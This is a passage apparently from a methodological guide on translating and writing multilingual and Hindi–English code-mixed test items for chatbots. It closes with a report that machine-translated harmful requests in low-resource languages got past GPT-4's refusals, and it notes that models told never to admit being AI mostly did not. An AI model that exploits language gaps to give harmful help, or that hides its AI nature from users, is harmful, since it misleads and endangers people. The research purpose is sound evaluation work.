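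A fluent speaker can then translate the text or edit a machine translation. The editors of HausaSafeLM had four tasks, which make a good checklist. They corrected the grammar and made the Hausa idiomatic, restored lost meaning, matched the formality to realistic use, and replaced Western organisations and situations with local ones. Lemofouet and colleagues left the other 7,000 examples unedited. One of their test prompts is still a question in Hausa about how to steal candles from Bath & Body Works, an American shop chain.

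The next step is back-translation, in which a second person who has not seen the original translates the Hindi into English and the researcher compares the two English texts. This exposes large errors well. In the Chinese MMLU data, Lin and colleagues found two items out of 228 in which the Chinese and English were entirely different questions. Both would have failed their automatic check, which measures how many words and phrases the back-translation shares with the original.

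Back-translation misses distinctions that English does not express. Both Hindi forms of "I want to go" come back as the same English sentence, *khush* and the stiffer *prasann* both come back as "happy", and the difference between respectful and familiar ways of referring to one's father is lost. A skilled back-translator may also repair a clumsy sentence without noticing. Very literal translations tend to do well because they are the easiest to reverse. Back-translation can also raise false alarms, as when a natural Hindi phrase comes back as odd English because the back-translator did a poor job. Items that come back clean therefore still need further checking.

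Speakers should next read the Hindi without the English beside it. They can rate how natural it sounds, describe the person they imagine writing it, and say whether that person would type this to a chatbot. It helps to mix in messages that Hindi speakers wrote themselves, without saying which are which, as Valentini and colleagues did with German and Spanish sentences. If the real messages average 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, a translated vignette that scores 3 needs work, while one that scores 4.3 is probably fine.

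Automatic checks are useful for deciding which items to read first, but they are poor at final approval. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o check the 119 rewritten Chinese questions, it passed all of them. Two people then checked the same 50 questions. One rejected a single question, which had lost a list of statements and become impossible to answer, and the other rejected four. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) found that programs that score translation quality gave longer texts in EU20 lower scores, with a correlation of −0.75 for one German dataset. A fixed cut-off would therefore flag long vignettes more often, whatever their quality. The same audit found that in 327 of 10,042 questions from that dataset, at least one translation had empty answer options, a fault that can be detected without a linguist.

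If the raters find the text stiff, editing it line by line may not be enough. Valentini and colleagues asked German and Spanish speakers to memorise what a prompt was asking for, rather than its words, and then write it afresh in their own language. A Hindi speaker could do the same with the vignette, and a second speaker could check the result against the list of fixed facts. When someone adapts the content, the English version should change to match. If the Hindi parents now worry about what the relatives will say, the English-language parents should have the same worry.

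A pilot shows whether readers understand the finished text as intended. Hupkes and Bogoychev piloted 50 questions in each language before commissioning the rest, and later had two new people answer every question. They discarded any question where either person thought the original answer was wrong or found the wording ambiguous. A vignette has no correct answer, but readers can still say what the writer wants and rate how strongly the parents object. If English readers give an average rating of 3 out of 5 and Hindi readers 4.5, the translation may have turned a disagreement into a veto. Hindi readers may instead take the same words more seriously, and asking a few of them to explain their ratings would help distinguish the two explanations.

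The pilot should include the exact prompts that the models will receive. In an early run by Lin and colleagues, the rewritten Chinese questions showed the label of every answer option twice. This mistake, together with one model's unreadable replies, made it look as if Chinese and GPT models responded differently to natural wording. The difference disappeared when the researchers corrected the labels.

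### Testing for measurement invariance

Even careful readers can miss an item that behaves differently in one language. A statistical test of measurement invariance looks for such items in the answers. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, uses this formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, g is the group (for translated items, the language version) and F is the distribution of answers. The equation holds if models with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers whichever version they receive. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only that a change in the trait moves the answers equally in each language. If only this weaker form holds, researchers can compare changes across languages, but not average levels.

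Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested translated benchmarks on about 100 models. They used a standard formula from educational testing for the chance that a model answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When the model's ability, θ, equals the item's difficulty, b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If translation raises the difficulty by 1.14, the average size of the shifts found in mathematics problems, the chance falls to 24%.

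An item's difficulty cannot be compared directly across languages, because models may be weaker in Swahili generally. Dhar and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these anchors to put the English and Swahili difficulties on one scale, then tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier in Swahili than in English. On average, difficulty had shifted significantly for 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the Global MMLU items. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%.

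Model rankings were again more stable across languages than individual items. When Dhar and colleagues selected the more informative half of the items in one language and used them to rank models in another, the typical correlation with the full test was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for Global MMLU. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle awkward wording better. Many of the 100 models are probably variants of the same few, which would make them less independent than 100 pupils.

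Researchers disagree about how strictly a test has to meet the standard, even for human surveys. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the creator of one index of people's values rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while another researcher has shown that the index lacks it across countries. When a model fails the same test in two languages, the cause may therefore be a weakness that the questionnaire already had.

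A study with eight models and 40 vignettes is too small for this kind of analysis, but a simpler version is possible. For each vignette, the researcher calculates how much more often the models recommend going abroad in English than in Hindi. If the gap is usually about 10 points and one vignette has a gap of 60, fluent speakers should reread that one first. They should correct it if they find a translation error and keep it otherwise. Deleting every vignette on which the advice differs would remove the effect that the study is meant to detect.

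Neither version of the test can detect a fault that affects all the items equally. If every Hindi vignette is too formal, the anchors are too formal as well, and the researcher will attribute the result to how the model behaves in Hindi. The best protection is to have a second person translate some of the vignettes independently. If the model's advice differs as much between the two Hindi wordings as between Hindi and English, the researcher has no good evidence that the language caused the difference.

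## Collecting test items from native speakers

Even a perfect Hindi translation of the job-abroad vignette contains only what the English-speaking author thought of. Hindi speakers writing about the same problem from scratch might ask how to break the news to their mother rather than whether to go. Researchers who want such items have to decide who writes them, what to show the writers beforehand, how narrowly to set the topic, and who checks the results. They also need a way for colleagues who can't read Hindi to understand the items.

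### Choosing the writers

Experts are the obvious choice for specialised subjects, since an ordinary speaker could not easily judge an answer about temple architecture. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture, written by 261 experts, including journalists, linguists, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu screenwriter. The questions are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish. OpenAI added Hinglish because code-switching is common in conversation. But when a linguist writes the message a worried 23-year-old would type to a chatbot, the result may be too tidy.

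Ordinary people are a better source for some kinds of test messages. For *REALITYTEST* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute studied whether chatbots admit to being AI when someone asks. It collected 3,152 replies to imagined conversations from 784 people in 49 countries, in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Mandarin. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and earned £12 an hour. They typed 1,956 of the replies and spoke the rest.

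A cheaper option is to recruit researchers who speak the language. More than 350 of them contributed to *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, in return for co-authorship. This brought in many languages that survey websites barely cover, but researchers are not typical speakers. To compensate, one group read its items aloud to parents and grandparents, and another spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said.

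A fluent writer may still never use the language with a chatbot. The table shows what participants in *REALITYTEST* reported.

| Language of the study | Use that language with AI | Largest country of residence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | South Africa (39%) |
| Spanish | 64% | Spain (61%) |
| French | 50% | France (51%) |
| Mandarin | 30% | Canada (30%) |
| Hindi | 13% | India (84%) |

The Hindi replies are therefore good evidence of how Hindi speakers phrase things, but weaker evidence of the messages chatbots receive. This mismatch matters less here than for the job-abroad vignette, because participants imagined someone who might be human, such as a bank employee. Researchers who want realistic chatbot messages should ask about language habits before recruiting, then decide whether to exclude people who would have written in English.

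### Showing the writers a situation

Writers who see an English vignette tend to translate it. Participants in the disclosure study instead read a description of a situation and the last message they had supposedly received, then wrote what they would say next to find out whether the sender was a person or an AI. In one situation, "Charlie" from a children's charity wants them to set up a monthly donation. The situations came from a survey of 503 people in the UK and from 50 Reddit threads, so the settings were largely British or American, even for replies in Hindi.

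Claude translated the situations and instructions, but participants wrote or spoke every reply themselves. A French-speaking researcher noticed that early translations lost the conversational tone, so the team told Claude to write what a native speaker would say. Even so, 18.9% of Mandarin participants and 13.3% of Hindi participants reported a good deal of awkward or confusing wording, compared with 7–9% in the other languages. People may answer a stiff message stiffly, so some of the human replies could also contain translationese.

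Other teams constrained the topic less. Hupkes and Bogoychev gave their writers paragraphs from popular Wikipedia pages in each language, after speakers had rated how local each topic was. *KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024), a set of prompts about everyday life in the Philippines, began with the country's most popular Google searches. These were mostly about news, translation and entertainment, so four Filipino speakers used them only to start brainstorming.

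*Global PIQA* left the topic almost entirely open, and this caused problems later. The organisers had asked for questions about the physical properties of objects, but they widened the definition because so many submissions were about something else. They also had to select 100 items per language from an uneven pool of 29,100.

For the job-abroad study, one line of everyday Hindi would be a reasonable compromise: "Your parents are unhappy about a job you have been offered abroad. Write what you would send to a chatbot." This gives every writer the same problem but lets them choose the reasons, tone and question. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a set of 31 prompts in Saudi dialect, adds two useful rules. A prompt should read like a real person's question and not contain vocabulary that the model can repeat back.

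### Reviewing the items

The four speakers first wrote 84 prompts for *KALAHI*. Then 17 Filipinos of different ages and incomes discussed the prompts in three focus groups, rewording some and splitting others. Their most useful point was that the best advice often depends on who is asking, so the researchers added details such as "I am not rich". They ended up with 150 prompts, each with several good and bad responses.

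Three speakers who had not worked on the set then chose between the best response and the bad ones. They picked the intended answer 89.1% of the time on average, and at least two of them picked it for 142 of the 150 prompts. The other eight need review, since the intended answer may reflect one writer's opinion. Hupkes and Bogoychev made their reviewers more independent by hiring them from a different company than the writers.

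An English translation beside each item lets people who don't speak the language check a test set. OpenAI's experts wrote one for every question, and the text replies in the disclosure study also have translations. For *Global PIQA*, a model produced the translations and speakers corrected them for 126 of the 136 language varieties. The speakers changed 48.7% of the translations and, in the process, 7.3% of the original items, so correcting the English was also a useful second review of the originals.

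An English translation is a poor basis for deciding which items to keep. *Global PIQA* dropped questions that looked trivially easy in uncorrected English translations, but translation can remove what makes a question difficult. The item's writer could add a short note on what the English loses, such as a respectful form used for a father.

Model-written drafts saved less work than might be expected. Of the 146 groups that contributed to *Global PIQA*, 16 used a model to draft items, then filtered and edited them. The two groups that reported how many drafts they kept had kept 14.6% and 22.0%.

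### Wording matters more than language for disclosure

In the disclosure study, only 31% of replies asked directly whether the other party was a human or an AI, and 37% did not probe at all. Some people asked about the other party's life or requested a video call, and a few tried to trick a model into revealing itself.

The researchers compared the replies with 100 machine-written questions. They converted the texts into numbers, as Creo did with chat messages, and measured the average distance between texts in each set, where 0 means no difference. It was 0.85 for the human replies and 0.53 for the machine-written questions. Replies that ignored the task explain little of this gap, because the human replies that were direct questions still averaged 0.78. However, 20 of the machine-written questions came from an earlier study and the other 80 from one model, so using several models and more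 varied instructions might have narrowed the gap.

Seventeen text models, each playing a role such as a customer service agent, then answered the direct questions. The share of replies in which a model said it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. In text, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variance in disclosure, the choice of model 18%, and language only 1–3%. Variance is a squared quantity, so a typical change of wording shifted a model's tendency to disclose about three to five times as much as a typical change of language.

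All these questions meant essentially the same thing, so the effect of their wording is a strong argument for having people write them. A researcher who relied on one question, or on twenty similar ones written by a model, could have badly misjudged the model being tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest disclosure rate, yet it disclosed less than half the time on a substantial group of questions.

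The same figures are evidence against a large effect of language. Each language had its own questions, so the 1–3% includes both any effect of Hindi itself and any consistent difference in what Hindi and English speakers ask. The two could have cancelled out, but there is no particular reason to expect that in all five languages. For this behaviour, a varied set of English questions would probably have given roughly the right average, though it could still have missed a model that does unusually badly in one language.

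The model's instructions mattered much more than the language. When a system prompt told the best-performing models never to say they were AI, they disclosed it in only 3–27% of cases.

Language sometimes matters more than this. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on *taarof*, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals. For instance, if an Iranian taxi driver says the ride is free, the passenger should insist on paying. The researchers prepared 450 scenarios in English, had five Persian speakers review them, and translated them into Persian. Where the situation called for taarof, five models gave the expected response 11 to 33 percentage points more often in Persian, even though the English scenarios were explicitly set in Iran.

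A question about being an AI has the same right answer in every language, but the right reply to the taxi driver depends on whose manners apply. Persian probably cued Iranian manners more readily than the words "in Iran" did. The right advice about parents may well depend on culture too. Translated items were enough to reveal this effect, so detecting a large difference between languages does not necessarily require items written by native speakers.

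### Questions filtered against a model

For each IndQA question, the experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each point a weight. A judge model checks the answer against each point, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. OpenAI had first tried every question on its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of these models failed. This filtering left room for later models to improve, but it distorts several comparisons.

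Suppose that models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 45 right, each gets another 15 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 25. If the researcher keeps only the 40 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, although they did equally well on the full set. OpenAI's filter is milder because it used several models, but the company acknowledges that the filter could put OpenAI models at a disadvantage.

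Filtering can also hide differences between languages. Suppose model A correctly answers 80 of 100 English questions and 40 of 100 Odia ones. Removing the questions it answered correctly leaves 20 in English and 60 in Odia. A now scores zero in both languages, and the 40-point gap disappears. OpenAI also advises against comparing IndQA scores between languages, though its reason is that the questions differ from one language to another. Researchers who filter should publish how many items they discarded in each language so that readers can work out the original gap.

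Others besides OpenAI follow this practice. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), native speakers try each new prompt once on a model, then revise or discard it if the answer is perfect. This suits a test of the hardest cases, but it would badly bias an estimate of how often Hindi speakers get poor advice, because it would remove the messages that received good advice. The Indian hospital questions that Gumma and colleagues collected have the opposite bias, because each was kept only if a doctor had approved GPT-4's answer.

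### Results from two sets of everyday situations

The *KALAHI* prompts resemble the job-abroad vignette more than most items written by native speakers do. In one, a nine-year-old at a family reunion says that their grandmother has held out her hand, and asks what to do. The best response is for the child to take her hand gently and touch it to their own forehead, a gesture of respect called *mano*, while shaking her hand is wrong.

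Montalan and colleagues calculated which response each of nine models assigned the highest probability. This was the best response for 25–46% of the prompts, compared with 24% for guessing and 89.1% for the three Filipino speakers. All nine were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about current chatbots.

The scoring also rewards what an average Filipino would do, which may differ from good advice. In one prompt, a parent who is not rich asks how to help an eight-year-old with severe flu. The researchers judged a suggestion to take the child to hospital culturally irrelevant because many families could not afford it, though a doctor might disagree. If a researcher scored advice about the job abroad by what most Hindi speakers would do, the test would also measure agreement with custom, and a chatbot could lose marks for thoughtfully objecting to the custom.

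*Global PIQA* tests practical knowledge more than advice. Its native questions have two possible answers, and about 60% of them depend on local foods, customs or other features of the culture. A second set contains 103 questions that two English speakers wrote to be as free of local culture as possible. A model translated these into the other languages, and speakers of those languages corrected the translations. The best closed models averaged over 90% on both sets, but accuracy was much lower in some languages. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each language.

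| Language | Translated questions (25% by guessing) | Native questions (50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the translated questions have four options and the native ones have only two. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model seems to do twice as well on the native questions, but it scores only 8 points above guessing on the translated set and 15 on the native set. The drop in Lingala is more striking because scores fall on the native questions even though their format is easier.

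Translation also limited which questions the English-based set could include. The organisers had to drop a question about sugar melting or dissolving because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both.

### Separating content from language

*Global PIQA* attributes the drop in Lingala to weak cultural knowledge. The Lingala writers may instead have written harder questions, just as the Tagalog writers in Hupkes and Bogoychev's study may have written easier ones. When each language has its own questions, the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

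In a crossed design, researchers give the model every item in both languages. For the job-abroad study, Hindi speakers would write one set of dilemmas and English speakers another, and translators would put each set into the other language. The percentages below are invented and show how often a chatbot recommends taking the job.

| Who wrote the dilemmas | Asked in Hindi | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
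| Hindi speakers | 40% | 48% |
| English speakers | 62% | 70% |

A study with only native items would compare 40% with 70% and report a gap of 30 points. Changing only the language (within each row) makes a difference of 8 points, and changing only the dilemmas (within each column) makes a difference of 22. Most of the gap therefore comes from what people wrote about. A study that only translated English dilemmas would have found just the 8-point difference.

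In real data, the effect of language often depends on the content. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on short questions about daily life. The models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesia. On questions about Iran, they scored about the same in Persian and English. *CARE* (2025) also found an advantage for the local language, clearer in Chinese than in Arabic or Japanese. The pattern seems different for moral dilemmas. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models generally did best in English, whether the dilemmas and reference judgments came from English, Chinese or several languages.

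Translation could also explain the local-language advantage. In a crossed design, every item is a translation unless its language matches its origin. Suppose that translation lowers the rate of recommendations by 5 points in either direction. The first row becomes 40% and 43%, and the second becomes 57% and 70%. The effect of language now appears to be 3 points for Hindi speakers' dilemmas and 13 for English speakers', although the models treat Hindi no differently. The average effect is still 8 points, but only because translation lowers the rate equally in both directions.

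To remove this problem, a second Hindi speaker can rewrite the Hindi originals in their own words, and an English speaker can do the same for the English ones, so that every version comes from someone other than the original author. A second translator helps too. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used language models to translate 847 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, and the main result was much the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with Google Translate. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), by contrast, used only one translation, although an effect of Arabic on simulated survey answers came mainly from the wording of the questions.

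Scoring can also create a false effect. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that most models answered local questions better in the local language, by about 3 to 6 points for the three strongest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to do 24 points better, but only because the scoring program could not read the format of its English answers. They left the model out of the analysis. Researchers should read some replies from all four cells of the table before interpreting any difference.

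Measuring the effect of content also takes more items than measuring the effect of language, because it involves comparing different dilemmas instead of two versions of the same one. If a chatbot nearly always gives the same advice on a dilemma in both languages, 40 dilemmas from each group would put the 22-point effect between about 1 and 43 points. With 200 from each group, the range would be roughly 12 to 32 points.

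Even then, "content" would combine several things. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out that many cultures can share a language and one culture can use several. If the Hindi speakers live in India and the English speakers in Britain, their dilemmas differ by country as well as by the author's language. A third group, of Indians who write their dilemmas in English, would help separate the two. This group would also be realistic, since English was the most common language in the ChatGPT histories that Indians donated to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. If these dilemmas resemble the Hindi ones and receive similar advice, the difference lies in what Indians ask about, whichever language they use.

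## Building test items in mixed language

Mixed Hindi–English has no standard form for a translator to aim at. "They are not happy" could become "woh khush nahi hain" or "woh happy nahi hain", or stay in English, and each would sound normal in the right message. A researcher who needs mixed items can use messages people have already written, ask bilingual speakers to write new ones, or have a model combine matching sentences from the two languages.

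Messages from logs and social media have realistic spelling, script and switch points, but they rarely come with a correct answer or a single-language version. For *CodeMixBench*, Yang and Chai (2025) compiled 30 existing mixed-language datasets for tasks such as labelling the language of each word, classifying sentiment and translating, but they had to generate the items that test knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. Singh wanted natural Hinglish questions with known answers but could not get access to two public collections, and so generated the questions instead. Logs are still a good source of patterns to copy, and the OLA researchers used Korean–English conversations from WildChat in this way.

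Bilingual writers can work to a specification, as OpenAI's experts did for the Hinglish questions in IndQA. But people who are told to mix languages will probably mix more than usual. It is safer to give writers a situation to respond to, as in the disclosure study, and keep the replies that happen to be mixed. This takes more writers, and the researcher cannot set the amount of mixing in advance.

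### How generation works

Generation usually starts from a parallel pair, the same sentence in two languages. An invented pair for the job-abroad study might be:

> I told them I got the offer, but they are not happy
>
> Maine unko bola ki mujhe offer mil gaya hai, lekin woh khush nahi hain

The researcher first decides which language will supply the grammar. A program or a model then matches words and phrases between the two languages, such as English "but" with Hindi *lekin* and "happy" with *khush*, and swaps some of them. With Hindi grammar, one result is "Maine unko bola ki mujhe offer mil gaya hai, but woh happy nahi hain", which is ordinary Hinglish. Many methods allow a switch only where the word order fits both languages, which linguists call the equivalence constraint. This matters for Hindi and English because Hindi, unlike English, normally puts the verb at the end of the clause.

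Singh used a bilingual dictionary to replace a target of 40% of the content words in 2,242 Hindi questions and their reading passages, and left pronouns, conjunctions and other function words in Hindi. The method takes little work and is easy to reproduce, but it cannot produce the original job-offer message, because "but" and the whole clause "I got the offer" are in English there.

Yang and Chai had GPT-4 Turbo make the swaps instead. They then discarded sentences that had too little mixing, that had changed in meaning according to an automatic similarity score, or that GPT-4 Turbo itself rated poor for naturalness, coherence or readability. The last check deserves little trust, since GPT-4o missed faulty questions in Lin and colleagues' study.

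A survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, recommends that the generation prompt define code-mixing and state where the model may switch languages, for instance only at noun phrases. Telling the model to act as a bilingual speaker works less well. A rigid rule such as "replace every noun" guarantees a certain amount of mixing but produces stilted sentences.

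### What speakers think of generated items

In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) compared four prompts for generating mixed-language questions. Their benchmark, CodeMixQA, contains 1,000 short factual questions that GPT-5.2 mixed with each of 12 other languages. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear in both their own script and Latin letters, which makes 16 variants. Native speakers rated 100 questions per variant for naturalness on a five-point scale, and 11 models answered the full set.

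| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness | Average model score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original English) | not rated | 16.9 |
| Mix, keeping English grammar | 2.99 | 14.9 |
| Mix by force | 3.53 | 14.5 |
| Mix selectively and naturally | 3.68 | 14.6 |
| Mix, keeping the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 14.4 |

Winata and colleagues report that mixing languages lowered scores by about 11% on average in relative terms. This was just over 2 points, because the questions were deliberately hard and scores started low. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8, while GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, lost about a quarter of its score.

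Nine of the 12 languages had only one rater, so comparisons between languages are unreliable because one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4. The preference for non-English grammar is much better supported because it appeared in all 16 variants. In French, the ratings were 3.22 with French grammar and 1.09 with English grammar.

Models scored half a point higher on the English-framed questions, but nearly all of that difference comes from the two GPT-OSS models. Across the other nine, the average difference is less than 0.1 points, and Llama 3.3 did better with non-English grammar. Choosing the more natural form is therefore unlikely to make a test much harder.

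A high naturalness rating does not guarantee that an item is mixed. One "mixed" question about a song on the Billboard chart scored 5, though it was entirely Spanish apart from the names. Researchers should report the amount of mixing alongside the ratings and explain how they calculated it. Winata and colleagues add the number of switches to the usual code-mixing index, which would raise the job-offer message's score from 38.5 to 54.

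A high rating does not mean that people would type the sentence. GPT-5.2's Hinglish often contained Devanagari, although the annotators noted that people mostly type Hinglish in Latin letters. The Devanagari version still got the higher rating, 4.93 against 4.54. It helps to ask raters separately whether the sentence is fluent and whether they would send it to a chatbot in that script. The choice of script can also affect results. It made no consistent difference across the 11 models, but GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.2 on Marathi–English questions in Devanagari and 11.7 on the same questions in Latin letters.

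Speakers also need to check the meaning. GPT-5.2 preserved it almost perfectly in Bengali, Spanish and Chinese, but averaged about 2.6 out of 5 for accuracy in Toba Batak, an Indonesian language. Some Urdu outputs answered or declined the question instead of rewriting it. Bilingual writers are a better source of test items in languages that models write this badly.

### Signs of a poor mixed item

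The faults in this table are common in generated text. The examples are invented variations on the job-offer message.

| Fault | Example | Why it looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random switch point | Maine them ko bola ki mujhe the offer mil gaya hai | "Them" and "the" interrupt Hindi phrases |
| Wrong script | मैंने उनको बोला कि I got the offer | Few people change keyboards in the middle of a casual message |
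| Ungrammatical join | Maine unko told ki I got the offer | Hinglish speakers would say *bola* or "tell kiya" |
| English words in formal prose | Maine unhein inform kiya ki mujhe job ka prastav prapt hua hai | Casual English sits inside the Hindi of an official letter |

CodeMixQA contains examples of the first and third faults. The French annotators complained that GPT-5.2 often switched a single article or preposition, which French speakers rarely do. An Italian item began "Su quale TV station did Belva Davis fare il suo debutto", where the English "did" governs the Italian verb "fare". Korean items often gave dates in the English order of day, month and year, even when most of the sentence was Korean.

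Automatic romanisation produces some odd spellings. A published Tamil example from Indi-RomCoM, a benchmark of romanised instructions, spells the word for "question" as "ghelvi", where Tamil speakers would normally type "kelvi". Real writers do vary their spelling, though. They write *nahi*, *nahin* and *nai* for the same Hindi word, so standardising these forms would make the test items less realistic.

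### Romanised instructions with different amounts of mixing

In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether more language mixing makes a task harder. They took 100 items from each of seven tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and word analogies, and mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. At each of three levels of mixing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced more types of word, starting with task terms such as "analogy" and ending with function words and whole clauses. Other programs then converted the text to Latin letters. This produced 8,400 items across the four languages.

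Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 63.4%, 61.9% and 61.2% at three increasing levels of language mixing. Most models did worse on the mixed items, though Qwen3-14B did 4 to 5 points better. Claude lost 5.3 points at the lightest level and only 2.2 more by the heaviest, although Das and colleagues describe a severe decline as mixing increases.

The levels are called 25%, 50% and 75%, but the model replaced an average of 25%, 29% and 36% of the replaceable English words, so the comparison covers a narrower range than the names suggest. The share also varied greatly by task. At the 25% level, it was 0.4% for items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, so these were almost entirely in English. Researchers should measure the mixing in the finished items and use that figure in their analysis instead of the target.

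There are other reasons to treat the results cautiously. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical scores and standard deviations at every level, which is surely a copying error. As evidence of naturalness, Das and colleagues mainly report how well raters agreed (an average of 0.615, where 1 is perfect), but raters can also agree that a sentence is unnatural.

### Including both single-language versions

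CodeMixQA and Indi-RomCoM compare mixed items only with English. The lower scores on mixed items could therefore reflect the mixing, the other language or, for romanised items, the spelling. Separating these causes requires a Hindi version of each item.

In Singh's study, three small open models answered questions about a supplied passage in English, Hindi and Hinglish. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models could recall facts such as the capital of a territory. They translated 2,619 questions into 18 Indian languages and made mixed versions for 11 of those languages. The table gives the percentage of faithful or correct answers and includes Sarvam-1, a model built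 for Indian languages.

| Study and model | English | Hindi | Hinglish | Hinglish minus English | Hinglish minus Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 24.2 | 24.4 | −62.0 | +0.2 |
| Singh, Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5 | 3.3 | 5.9 | −75.6 | +2.6 |
| Mazumder and colleagues, Sarvam-1 | 73.7 | 43.9 | 72.9 | −0.8 | +29.0 |

Llama did 62 points worse in Hinglish than in English, but mixing does not explain the difference, because Llama did just as badly in Hindi. Without the Hindi test, Singh's results would have suggested that mixing was the cause. Across 2,242 matched pairs of Hindi and Hinglish questions, this kind of mixing probably changed Llama's rate by no more than about 3 points in either direction.

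The comparison with English is looser. Only 1,190 questions were in English, so nearly half of the Hindi questions had no English counterpart and may have been harder. A difference in difficulty cannot explain the whole gap, because even if Llama had failed every unmatched question, its 543 faithful Hindi answers would cover 46% of the matched questions, still about 41 points below English. Scoring may explain some of the rest, since a correct answer written in English would share no words with a Hindi reference.

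Mistral, the third model, gave faithful answers to 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions. Mixing languages could hardly have lowered that rate, so a similar result in Hinglish is not evidence that mixing is harmless. Pilot items should be easy enough in both languages that a drop in faithful answers would be visible.

Leaving out Hindi would have caused the opposite mistake with Sarvam-1. The model scores almost as well in Hinglish as in English, but a test without Hindi would miss that it scores 29 points higher in Hinglish than in Hindi. Mazumder and colleagues found the same pattern in general-purpose models with up to 14 billion parameters. Scores on mixed-language questions were within about 5 points of English scores on average, while scores on questions in an Indian language alone were as much as 50 points below English.

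English names probably account for much of that advantage. Llama 3.1 8B answered 51% of the questions correctly when they were entirely in Telugu, 51% when only the name was in Telugu, and 64% when only the name was in English. Rewriting the questions in Latin letters helped much less than adding English words. People do type names such as "Sicily" in English, so the benefit is real for factual questions. The job-abroad vignette contains no names, so it may not benefit.

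The Hindi questions may also have been more clumsily worded than the mixed ones, which would make mixing seem to help. Speakers checked 100 question templates per language, which took one to two hours, and a program then inserted the names. This saves time but misses errors that appear only in the finished sentence. One published Hindi question about the Kingdom of Sicily has *Sicily ka samrajya ki* where the grammar requires *Sicily ke samrajya ki*.

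For the job-abroad study, a mixed message in Latin letters needs three companions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English | I told them I got the offer, but they are not happy |
| Hindi in Devanagari | मैंने उनको बोला कि मुझे ऑफ़र मिल गया है, लेकिन वो खुश नहीं हैं |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Maine unko bola ki mujhe offer mil gaya hai, lekin woh khush nahi hain |
| Mixed, in Latin letters | Maine unko bola ki I got the offer but woh khush nahi hain |

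The two Hindi versions differ only in script. Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of adding more English to a romanised message.

Even a difference between those rows may not be a special effect of mixing. Suppose that the chatbot recommends the job in 70% of English conversations and 50% of romanised Hindi ones. A rate of 60% for the mixed message would be unsurprising, since the message is partly in each language. A rate of 35%, lower than in either language alone, would suggest that the mixing itself had changed the advice. In all three rows of results from Singh and Mazumder and colleagues, the mixed-language score falls between the two single-language scores, close to Hindi in one study and close to English in the other.

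## Testing safety behaviour across languages

A model can fail a safety test by giving harmful help or by refusing a harmless request, and the language of the prompt may affect both. Much of the evidence about harmful help comes from requests machine-translated from English. These resemble some users' messages much more than others'.

### Translated harmful requests

In 2023, Yong and other researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got 79% of them past GPT-4's refusals, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages, as Lemofouet and colleagues recount. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, distinguished that same year between people who deliberately seek a harmful answer and people who write in their own language and get an unsafe answer by accident. Harmful content was about three times as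 likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

Ordinary use and deliberate misuse call for different statistics. For ordinary users, the important figure is the failure rate in the language they write, and languages with many users should count for more. Someone intent on misuse can choose any language, so the language with the highest failure rate matters even if hardly anyone uses it with chatbots.

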